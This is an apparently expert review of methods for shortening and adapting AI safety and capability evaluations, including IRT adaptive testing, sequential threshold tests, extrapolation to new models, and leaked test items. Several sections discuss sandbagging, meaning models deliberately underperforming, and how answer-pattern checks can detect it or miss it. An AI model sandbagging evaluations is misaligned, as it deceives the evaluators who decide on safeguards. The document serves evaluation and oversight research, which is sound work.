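*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) extended Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. Four of them score whether the model responds safely to harmful or adversarial requests. The other two use multiple-choice questions. SafetyBench covers seven categories of safety, and WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, is the only one of the six that tests for dangerous knowledge. The paper counted a wrong answer on WMDP-Bio as a safe response.

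They had results for 29 to 82 models on each benchmark. In each trial they held out ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and ranked the ten by estimated ability. They then compared this ranking with the full benchmark's ranking, and averaged the rank correlation over 70 to 100 random choices of the ten models. The table shows the number of adaptive items needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation from the same number of randomly chosen items.

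| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Adaptive items for 0.90 | Random items, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

AIR-Bench is much longer than it needs to be for ranking models. With 38 random items, the correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for 38 adaptive ones. Using six items instead of 5,694 is a reduction of 99.9%, but an evaluator could have cut more than 99% of the items without any calibration by choosing 38 at random.

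The same is largely true of WMDP-Bio. Choosing the 78 questions adaptively raised the correlation from 0.86 to 0.90. With 234 questions, adaptive selection reached 0.92 and random selection 0.91. A fixed set of 234 informative questions also reached 0.92, with the advantage that every model answers the same questions.

On SafetyBench, random selection did better than adaptive selection, reaching 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Perhaps 19 calibration models were too few to estimate the properties of 11,435 items, so the method kept choosing items that had looked informative by chance. That can't be the whole explanation, because WMDP-Bio had just as few calibration models. On HarmBench, random selection was slightly better at the size shown, and Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that any small sample can easily capture the differences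 between models on that benchmark.

They also tried to predict where adaptive testing would help, expecting the most benefit when a few items discriminate much better than the rest. By this measure, SafetyBench should have benefited greatly and SimpleSafetyTests very little, but the results were roughly the opposite. An evaluator should therefore compare adaptive selection with random selection on past models before relying on it.

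A short test with a rank correlation of 0.90 can also badly misplace the most dangerous model. If a test of ten models ranks the one with the most hazardous knowledge fourth and leaves the other nine in the right order, the rank correlation is still 0.93. A developer that restricted only the test's top three models would then release the one with the most hazardous knowledge.

Adaptive testing also saves little money. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 running 29 models on all of SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, or roughly $3.50 a model. Adaptive testing works best on large pools of short questions, which are the tests evaluators can most easily afford to run in full.

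### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, collected results from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Seven test whether a model refuses harmful requests or over-refuses, meaning it declines harmless requests that look suspicious. The eighth, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. None of the eight measures how much harm a model is capable of doing.

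They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. Three factors explained 77% of the variance, compared with 69% for two and 47% for one. They named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The number of factors is somewhat uncertain, since one version of parallel analysis kept only two, but a single safety factor fitted badly.

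Models that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. Averaging the three scores therefore cancels out much of the difference in how strictly models refuse. A test of 25 adaptively chosen items had a rank correlation of only 0.79 with this average. The correlation rose to 0.96 when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that higher scores meant stricter refusal on all three benchmarks.

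The effect was just as clear for the average of all eight benchmarks. With 25 random items, reversing that one score raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82. This was a bigger improvement than replacing random selection with any of the other methods tested. Before trying to improve item selection, an evaluator should check that it makes sense to combine the scores.

To test adaptive selection, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on three-quarters of the models and predicted full benchmark scores for the rest. About ten adaptive items were enough for useful estimates on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which reduced the number of items by 97% to 99%. Errors were 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items, and rank correlations were between 0.92 and 0.94. With 25 items, errors were only 4% to 21% lower than with random selection. With 50 items, random selection was at least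 as good on five of the eight benchmarks.

The two studies' results differ on HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from adaptive selection. The studies used different models and slightly different sets of items, and one measured errors in scores while the other measured rankings. The difference matters little in practice, because both found that a few dozen randomly chosen items from most of these benchmarks do nearly as well as adaptively chosen ones.

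Both studies count a reduced test as successful if it recovers the full benchmark's scores or ranking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a test can do this without predicting whether a model is safe in use, and that its items may not remain informative for future models.

### Unusual patterns of answers

A model might deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. IRT can partly check for this because it gives the model's chance of passing each item, given its estimated ability. If a model fails many easy items but passes many hard ones, its pattern of results is improbable even if its total score looks normal.

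Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this check on HarmBench. They instructed some models to be extra cautious during the test, either throughout or only on certain items, so their scores made them look safer than they normally were. With the check set to raise a false alarm for 10% of ordinary models, it caught at least 90% of the runs with selective caution. It caught only 35% of the runs with caution throughout, because a model that is always cautious looks like an ordinary model that refuses more. Comparing the result with the same model's earlier ability estimate caught most of the remaining cases, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of each kind.

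These figures probably overstate how well the checks would work in a dangerous capability evaluation. The models were following a simple instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test any trained to avoid detection. A new model also has no earlier estimate for comparison.

Adaptive testing weakens the check for sandbagging. It chooses items that the model has about a 50% chance of passing, so neither a pass nor a failure is surprising. The experiment on HarmBench used 196 items, and a smaller version used 100, but after only ten well-matched adaptive items, almost any pattern of answers would look normal. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging should therefore add some items that the model should pass easily, even though they provide little information about its ability.

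### Estimating an ability or reaching a verdict

Ling and colleagues treat choosing the next item and deciding when to stop as separate problems. The right stopping rule depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate a model's capability or decide whether it crosses a threshold.

Suppose the capability threshold is at θ = 1. A model with an estimated ability of −1 and a standard error of 0.6 is more than three standard errors below it. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the model is below the threshold can stop there, although a precise estimate would take more items. If the estimate were 0.9, the evaluator would need a standard error of about 0.06 to be 95% confident that the model was below the threshold. That would take about 270 items with a discrimination of a = 2, and few dangerous capability evaluations have that many.

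If the goal is a verdict on whether a model is above or below a threshold, the adaptive loop should select items with difficulty close to that threshold, as in a fixed test, rather than close to the model's ability.

Stopping early can also raise the false alarm rate. Suppose an evaluator runs an ordinary significance test with a 5% false alarm rate, but checks the result at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as it is significant. The overall false alarm rate is then about 14%, because chance alone could produce a significant result at any of the five checks.

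*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends a correction that clinical trials use for the same problem, which is to apply a stricter significance limit at every check. With five checks, a result has to be significant at about the 1.6% level before the evaluator may stop, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. The paper's stopping rules include one for when a score is precise enough and another for when it is clearly above or below a threshold. On general benchmarks for 206 models that handle both images and text, stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points cut the cost by 80%.

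*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that needs no calibration models. Evaluators often run each item several times because a model's answers vary. As the results come in, optstop calculates a range of plausible values for the success rate on each item and each task, and stops when the range is narrow enough. Every item stays eligible, including those that all earlier models failed. In nine trials on general benchmarks, each with about 2,000 planned runs, optstop cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100.

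A stopping rule based on precision is risky when successes are rare. After a long series of failures, the range of plausible success rates is narrow and close to zero, so the rule would stop testing even though a single success could change the verdict. If the measured success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before deciding whether to stop. The lowest success rate in the nine trials was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, although Pilditch tested it separately.

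### A sequential test of a threshold

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is designed to reach a verdict. The evaluator chooses two success rates, one acceptable and one that would require extra safeguards. After each attempt, they calculate how much more probable the results so far would be at the higher rate than at the lower one.

Take 20% as the acceptable rate and 50% as the rate that requires safeguards. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Let α be the false alarm rate that the evaluator will accept, and β the rate of missed crossings. Then:

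- flag the model if the ratio reaches (1 − β) / α
- clear the model if the ratio falls to β / (1 − α)
- otherwise, make another attempt

If both error rates are 5%, the limits are 19 and 0.053. Six straight failures lower the ratio to 0.060, still just above the lower limit. A seventh lowers it to 0.037, and the evaluator clears the model. If the model instead starts with four straight successes, the ratio rises to 39, and the evaluator flags the model.

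If missed crossings are worse than false alarms, the evaluator can reduce β to 1% and leave α at 5%. The lower limit then falls to 0.0105. Nine straight failures give a ratio of 0.0146 and ten give 0.0091, so it takes ten to clear the model. The stricter standard requires only three extra attempts if the model keeps failing. One success almost cancels two failures, so a model with one success would need 12 failures before the evaluator cleared it.

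A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 28 to keep both error rates at or below 5%. The sequential test needs roughly half as many on average if the model's true success rate is 20% or 50%. It tends to run longest when the true rate is about 35%, where either verdict is quite likely. Evaluators usually set a maximum number of attempts and have to decide in advance what to do if the test reaches it without a verdict.

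The same calculation works with IRT. For an item with a = 2 and b = 1, a model with θ = 0.3 has a 20% chance of passing and a model with θ = 1 has a 50% chance. Seven failures on such items would be enough to choose θ = 0.3 over θ = 1. If the items differ, the evaluator uses each item's two probabilities to update the ratio.

The verdict is reliable only if the two rates are well chosen. Someone planning a cyberattack might be satisfied with a 5% chance of success, and a model with that success rate has about a 70% chance of failing seven times in a row. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, but ten failures on the same simulated network may share a cause and be weak evidence of how the model would do on another network.

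### What carries over to agents

Adaptive testing has had its clearest successes with thousands of short questions. An evaluator of agents may have only a few dozen tasks, each of which takes hours, and none may match the model's ability. With only five simulated networks, for example, an adaptive test has few options to choose from. The evaluator might do better to start with the hardest network, because a model that can take it over probably doesn't need testing on the easier ones.

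*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) tried the adaptive loop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The paper estimated a separate ability for each model and each scaffold, then added the two to predict the ability of an untested combination.

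For 30 held-out combinations, the ability predicted before a combination had attempted any tasks was wrong by 0.79 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of passing into a 69% chance. Testing on randomly chosen tasks took about ten tasks to become equally accurate. After about 40 tasks, using the prediction or choosing tasks adaptively made little difference.

A full run of SWE-bench Verified costs between $350 and $500, so the first ten tasks cost about $7 to $10. The saving would be larger on tasks that cost hundreds of dollars each. But Ge and colleagues' method works only if both the model and the scaffold have already appeared in other combinations, so it can't predict the ability of a new model, which is what a developer most often needs to test before release.

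Decisions about agents can require many more tasks. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed complete results from four agent benchmarks as if the evaluator had seen only some of the tasks. After each partial run, the evaluator could judge which of two agents had the higher score on the full benchmark or leave the comparison unresolved.

Huang counted a partial run as sufficient if it met three conditions. It gave the wrong answer no more than 5% of the time in either direction, it nearly always included enough tasks from every group (such as each software project), and it left no more than 25% of comparisons unresolved. The smallest sufficient runs were:

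| Benchmark | What the agents do | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Operate everyday apps | 15% |
| tau-bench | Serve customers using tools | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Repair software | More than 95% |

Running a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks kept wrong verdicts rare, but only because the evaluator left 94% of comparisons unresolved. An error rate can look excellent if only the easiest cases get a verdict, so anyone reporting one should also report how often there was no verdict.

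In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the starting prediction mattered little after 40 tasks, while Huang needed about 450 tasks from the same benchmark. These results are compatible because 40 tasks are enough for a rough estimate but not for separating two agents whose full scores differ by one or two points. If an agent passes about half its tasks, its score on 40 random ones has a standard error of about eight percentage points. When Huang tested instead whether one agent was better by more than ten points, the share of tasks needed fell to 35% for SWE-bench Lite but was still 90% for SWE-bench Verified.

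Huang also tested running the cheapest tasks first. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but they never included enough tasks from every kind of customer service and led to several wrong conclusions. That experiment compared only four agents. Still, a safety evaluator who starts with the cheapest tasks could leave out the longest and most expensive ones, which are often the most realistic.

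These experiments compared agents with each other, not with a capability threshold, and Huang fixed the order of the tasks before each replay. Choosing the order adaptively might reduce the number of tasks needed. The results therefore don't show how many tasks an adaptive test of a dangerous agentic capability would need.

Adaptive testing is also slow, because each attempt has to finish before the evaluator can choose the next. Ten failed attempts in a row, each as long as the quickest successful attack on Zero Energy, would take 53 hours. An evaluator with one week of access could do that for one network, but not for many.

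A reasonable compromise is to run the attempts in batches, for example five at a time, and update the sequential test after each batch. Checking less often does not weaken the error limits, so ten failures would still clear the model, and they would take less than 11 hours. The evaluator would sometimes pay for a few unnecessary attempts, but at around $50 each, that is usually cheaper than losing two days.

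Adaptive tests also give each model a different set of items. Ling and colleagues note that this makes results harder to compare and reproduce, and they recommend keeping a complete record of the test. A regulator could object that one model had easier tasks than another, and the developer's answer would depend entirely on the estimated item properties. With a few long tasks, it is simpler to give every model the same tasks and adapt only the number of attempts.

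One advantage of long tasks is that evaluators can grade them in stages. An agent that completes 25 of the 32 steps in a network attack has shown more capability than an agent that stops at step 2, but pass-or-fail scoring counts both as failures. Ge and colleagues' method accepts only passes and failures, but other versions of IRT can use partial scores. Pilditch found that optstop saved an average of 95% of runs with continuous scores, compared with 73% with pass-or-fail scores. That evidence comes from writing tasks graded from 0 to 10, though, and the steps of an attack depend on one another much more than the qualities of an essay do.

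An average of partial scores can still hide how often a model completes the attack. Suppose two models each complete 16 of the 32 steps on average. The first always gets stuck after step 16. The second fails at the start in half its attempts and completes all 32 steps, taking over the network, in the other half. A stopping rule that waits for a precise average would give both models the same score, so the evaluator should run the sequential test on complete attacks and use the partial scores to decide which tasks to run more times.

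## Models unlike those used for calibration

Short tests, adaptive tests and score predictions all rely on results from earlier models, so they work best on a new model that resembles those. Predicting inside the range of the data is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. A new model may be similar to the calibration models, or it may be stronger than all of them. Its developer may also have trained it differently, so that it reaches an ordinary overall score by passing an unusual set of items. (*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same two words for tasks, where extrapolation means predicting results on tasks the model hasn't attempted.)

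Safety evaluators often have to extrapolate. The first model to cross a capability threshold is, by definition, more capable in that respect than every earlier model, so the calibration data can't show how the short test relates to the full test above the threshold. Results are much easier to predict for a small, cheap model that resembles dozens of others, but such a model is also less likely to be dangerous.

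### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures how much accuracy is lost. It compares 11 ways of estimating a full benchmark score from 50 items, using 19 benchmarks with results for 83 to 448 models each. Eighteen of the benchmarks consist of short language tasks, such as medical exam questions and school mathematics, and the other is ImageNet, a set of photographs to classify. None tests a dangerous capability or an agent.

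For interpolation, they picked 75% of the models at random for calibration and tested the methods on the rest. For extrapolation, they ranked the models by accuracy on the full benchmark, calibrated on the bottom half, and tested on the top 30%. They ran each experiment 100 times. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
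|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse-propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On models similar to those used for calibration, using ridge regression to predict the full score from the answers to 50 random items reduced the error by 37% on average, compared with 30% for tinyBenchmarks' more elaborate method. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets raised the reduction only to 42%, so most of the benefit came from the regression and little from the choice of items.

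On stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average, and using four times as many items barely helped. The search through 10,000 sets did worse than the plain average on every benchmark.

Part of the reason is that a regression pulls unusual scores towards the average. Suppose the calibration models have a mean score of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. A score on 50 random items has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best straight line discounts about a third of any distance from the mean:

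predicted score = 40 + 0.68 × (sample score − 40)

This caution is sensible for a model with a true score of 45. But a model with a true score of 80 would score about 80 on the sample, and the line would predict 67.

With 200 items, the line would shrink the distance by only about a tenth, and the error for that model would be about 4 points. Zhang and colleagues still found an error of 11.1 points with 200 items, so the error must also have another cause. Strong models probably pass nearly all the items that separated the weak ones, as with mRMR.

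A developer could miss a threshold crossing if the estimate for a strong model is too low. Even when the calibration and test models came from the same pool, Bowyer and colleagues noticed that their method's estimates were slightly too low for the best models and slightly too high for the worst.

They also repeated the extrapolation test with calibration models from the bottom 70% instead of the bottom half, which left no gap between them and the test models. The root-mean-square error of their mRMR method fell only from 11.4 to 8.6 points, still more than twice the random sample's 3.8. A developer therefore can't assume that a regression will extrapolate accurately to a new model, even one only slightly more capable than its predecessors.

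### Correcting predictions with a random sample

Augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that beat the plain average on stronger models. Despite the name, its logic is simple:

1. Predict the new model's result on every item in the benchmark.
2. Run a random sample of the items.
3. For each sampled item, subtract the prediction from the actual result.
4. Add the average of these errors to the average prediction.

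In one line,

estimate = average prediction for all items + average of (result − prediction) for the sample

For example, a model's predicted pass rate on a benchmark of 1,000 items might be 62%. The evaluator runs 100 random items, for which the predicted pass rate is 60%, and the model passes 71. The predictions for the sample were 11 points too low on average, so the evaluator adds 11 points to 62% and estimates 73%. A plain average would have given 71%. The two-point difference corrects for a sample that was predicted to be slightly harder than the whole benchmark.

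If every prediction had been 20 points lower, the average prediction would be 42% and the average error 31 points, so the estimate would still be 73%. If the predictions were useless, such as the same number for every item, the estimate would equal the plain average. This protection requires a random sample, because errors on hand-picked items may not be typical of the rest.

Zhang and colleagues made the predictions by fitting a ridge regression to each new model's results on the sample, with the calibration models' results on the same items as inputs. Better predictions have less variable errors, which makes the estimate more precise. If predictions and results have a correlation of ρ, and the sample is a small part of the benchmark, using the predictions multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it by 13%.

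The measured gain for stronger models was about that size. With 50 items, AIPW reduced the error by 12.6% on average and beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. For similar models, the reduction was 30.4%. With 200 items and stronger models, it was only 2.3%.

Adding about 15 random items to the original 50 would also reduce error by 12.6%. When items take little time and few resources to run, an evaluator can run more of them instead. On stronger models, 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 points for AIPW with 50 items. The paper says that doubling the random sample beats every other method even on similar models, but its own averages contradict this. The error was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.9 points with 50 items and a regression. AIPW could be more useful when each task takes a lot of time or resources to run, but it needs the calibration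 models' results on every task, and those take a lot of time or resources to collect too.

AIPW's accuracy also depends on how similar the new model is to the calibration models. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by how much more often two models pass and fail the same items than chance would produce. Two models that each pass 80% of items would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. For almost every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger when similarity was lower. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items was more accurate on average than a plain average over 100 items, but less accurate for the least similar models. An evaluator can estimate similarity from the sampled items before deciding how far to trust a prediction.

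### Why BenchPress did better on new releases

BenchPress's results seem more encouraging, but they come from an experiment that was easier in several ways. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to earlier models, its median error on 27 new releases was 4.83 points with five scores revealed.

A revealed score summarises a whole benchmark. MMLU-Pro alone has 12,032 questions, so its score contains very little sampling error, while the methods Zhang and colleagues tested used only 50 answers. The revealed scores also came from the new model itself, so they measured its strength directly.

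Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the new releases by date, so some could easily score below the best earlier model, whereas in the other study's extrapolation test, every new model was stronger than every calibration model.

The two papers also summarise errors differently. BenchPress reports a median, which does not reflect the size of the largest misses, while the other paper reports an average that includes them. In a separate analysis of all 84 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times the error for the easiest.

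The BenchPress paper's own checks support the point about similarity. BenchPress predicted scores for the newest third of the models less accurately when fitted to the oldest third than when fitted to the middle third. Predictions were also better when the score matrix included a close counterpart of the model being predicted, but removing other models from the same developer made no clear difference.

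High-scoring models were easier to predict than low-scoring ones when the score matrix included similar models. A strong model is hard to predict when the matrix has no similar models, which may be the case for the first model to cross a threshold.

### Models trained differently

Two models with the same score can pass different items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH. Two versions of Llama 3 70B differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction.

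Their method adds a distance to the simplest form of item response theory:

P = σ(θ − b − distance)

The method places every model and item on a two-dimensional map, and a model is more likely to pass items near it. When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of passing at a distance of 0 and a 27% chance at a distance of 1.

Some of the differences on the map had little to do with ability. Items with the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", often lay close together. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by four correct answers on a 250-item task, but one was about 30 points better when the answer was A and the other about 35 points better when it was C. In a separate experiment with 18 models, this grouping was stronger when the evaluator scored the option's letter rather than its text.

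Such quirks affect short tests more because their answers may not be balanced. Suppose a model scores 15 points above its average when the correct answer is A and 15 below when it is C. If a 100-item test has 35 As and 15 Cs instead of 25 of each, the model's score rises by 3 points even though it is no more capable. The evaluator can check for this by shuffling the options and running the items again.

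The problem is more serious for specialist models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for hacking, and 5% of the items in a general benchmark involve hacking. A random sample of 50 items would contain two or three of them on average, and none about 8% of the time. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 50, enough for a separate hacking score. Evaluators who use a short test should therefore ask what the developer trained the model to do and add items on that subject.

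### New tools and scaffolds

A new tool can make some tasks much easier and leave others unchanged. If a web browser turns one task from a near-certain failure into a near-certain pass, the score rises by about ten percentage points on a ten-task test and about one on a hundred-task test. Lengthening the test reduces this effect less if the tool helps with every task of the same kind.

An evaluator can find out what has changed by running an already-tested model with both the old and the new scaffold. If all tasks become easier by a similar amount on the ability scale, the agent has become generally better, and the old difficulty estimates still rank the tasks correctly. If a few tasks change much more than the rest, those tasks need new estimates. Each task needs several attempts, because a single pass after a single failure may be luck.

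A developer that keeps updating one agent can also calibrate on its earlier versions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) fits an item response theory model to an agent's past runs and reuses a fixed subset of questions on later runs. This should work better for small updates than for a change of the underlying model, which might make the agent unlike any of its earlier versions.

### Leaked items

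Test items sometimes end up in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. When asked to solve one problem from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then continued through the following test problems in order. The study counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced both the complete question and the reference answer. By that strict rule, 9.1% of HumanEval had leaked into DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% into Hy3-preview-Base.

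If items leak at random, scores on a short test and a long one rise by the same amount on average, though the short test's gain varies more. But items in a short test that many people reuse are much more likely to leak. If 50 of MMLU's 14,000 questions leak, the full score can rise by at most 0.4 points. If all 50 belong to a fixed 100-item version, that version's score can rise by as much as 50 points. The risk is real because, according to *MINCE* (2026), both the Open LLM Leaderboard and a standard software package for running benchmarks include the tinyBenchmarks subsets.

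One way to check whether a model has memorised a test item is to give it the start and see whether it completes the rest word for word. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem that says Jerica is twice Louis' age. A model that continues "Jerica is" with exactly those words has very likely memorised the problem. Developers can also search their training data for test items, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier research in which exact-match searches missed paraphrased items and datasets derived from a benchmark.

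Rewording the items is another check. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes BenchDrift, a program that rewrites problems without changing their meaning and records whether the model's result changes between pass and fail. Changes in both directions suggest that the model is sensitive to wording. If many more passes turn into failures than failures into passes, the model may have memorised the originals. The simplest protection for a short test is to draw a new random set of items from a private pool for each model.

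### Deliberate underperformance

A correction based on a random sample can't help if the model fails the sampled items on purpose. AIPW would count the failures as genuine and lower the estimate. A longer test provides more data for checks on the pattern of answers, but doesn't help much if the model underperforms evenly.

An evaluator can also check whether a model is hiding an ability by predicting its score on one test from its scores on others. Suppose BenchPress predicted a score of 60 on a hacking test, with a 90% range of the usual width, from 46.5 to 73.5. An actual score of 40 would be a reason to investigate, though it might only mean the model is bad at hacking. The check would miss a model that lowered its score from 60 to 50, or one that underperformed on every test. It also needs tests that predict one another, so an evaluator who removes all redundancy from a portfolio can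 no longer use it.

### Recalibrating a short test

A short test eventually becomes too easy. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of two models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA but differed by more than 20 points on a harder version.

When an evaluator adds harder items and refits the test on newer models, the old and new scales won't match, because each sets the average ability of its own calibration models to zero. The usual remedy is to keep some old items as anchors. In this invented example, four anchors have been through both calibrations:

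| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |

The first three anchors became about 1 unit easier because the newer models are about 1 unit stronger on average. The evaluator adds 1 to every new difficulty to return to the old scale. Anchor 4's difficulty fell by 2 units more than the others', perhaps because it leaked or a new tool helps with it, so the evaluator drops it. Psychometricians call such a change differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* looks for it in translated questions by testing whether an item becomes harder or easier after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language.

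Wang and colleagues built a test that adds new items when a model is too strong or too weak for the existing ones. They calibrated the original items on nine reference models, each of which attempted every item 40 times. For a model outside the range of those items, a search program writes new items that the model passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt the new items so that they can be placed on the original scale. The four subjects tested were refusing harmful requests, over-refusal, following instructions and resisting pressure to agree with the user.

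If a new model is much stronger than the reference models, calibrating new items for it again requires extrapolation. Suppose the strongest reference model is 3 units below the new one. It would pass an item matched to the new model's ability only about twice in 40 attempts. The standard error of the item's estimated difficulty would be about 0.74, compared with 0.32 if the reference model's ability matched the item's difficulty. The evaluator can add the new model to the reference group later, but must assess it first.

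Recalibration also costs money. *MINCE* uses seven calibration models, compared with the roughly 296 it gives for tinyBenchmarks, but runs a larger subset of items. Using fewer models would cut the cost of calibration for PaperBench from about $2.8 million to $66,500. *MINCE* also reports average errors 12 times smaller than tinyBenchmarks' on MMLU and 3.3 times smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but some of that improvement must come from running more items.

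Changing the items is a problem for prediction methods that require every model to have answered the same questions. Helm and colleagues avoid this by comparing the answers that models gave to similar questions. With eight answers per task on 18 general tasks, combining their method with others gave an average error of 7.3 points, compared with 9.2 for the plain average of the eight answers.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that recent evaluations predict future performance better than results pooled over time. It suggests that evaluators could refresh a benchmark when its scores become outdated, rather than at fixed intervals. To detect this, evaluators can run 50 random items from the full pool alongside the short test and compare the two estimates of the full score. For one model, the random sample has a standard error of about 7 points, so only a gap of 14 points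 or more would be distinguishable from sampling noise. Averaged over five new models, a gap of about 6 points would be enough. Evaluators with only a few dozen agentic tasks have no large pool to sample from and may have to rerun the whole suite on each new generation of models.

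## What a small test can say about rare success

Short tests and score predictions estimate a model's average performance, but a safety evaluator may also need to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, even rarely. Success can be rare in three ways. A model may succeed on only a few of its attempts at a task, it may have an ability that matters for only a few tasks, or it may be one of only a few models with that ability. The chance of noticing an ability confined to a few tasks or models depends on which ones the evaluator tests, while the chance of noticing occasional success depends mainly on how many attempts the model gets. Small tests often miss occasional success. Most of the evidence below comes from harmful chatbot answers and school mathematics, with one real test of a dangerous agentic ability.

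### Why one success is enough

An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If a model has a 1% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. At $10 an attempt, roughly the average for AISI's cyber tasks, those attempts would cost $5,000.

Retrying helps less when failure has consequences. A failed intrusion might alert a network's defenders, and a failed laboratory procedure uses up materials. But asking a chatbot the same question again takes almost no effort. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that if a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one such answer a day on average.

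### What a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing 25 straight attempts, so an evaluator who ran only 25 would probably see no sign of the ability.

To work out what n failures rule out, the evaluator finds the success rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the answer for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect:

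95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons when n is above 30.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit | 3/n | Chance of missing a 2% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 0.82 |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 0.60 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 0.13 |
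| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.002 |

It takes 59 straight failures to rule out a 5% success rate, 299 to rule out 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. If each attempt took as long as the quickest successful attack on Zero Energy, 299 attempts run one after another would take 66 days. Even a sequential threshold test would need nearly 300 straight failures to reject a 1% rate.

The upper limit is not an estimate of the success rate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that using it as one to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a model fails 30 attempts at each of ten tasks. The upper limit for each task is 9.5%. If those were the true rates, a round of one attempt at each task would include a success 63% of the time. But the evaluator has already run 30 such rounds without a success, and at those rates the probability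 of that is about one in ten trillion.

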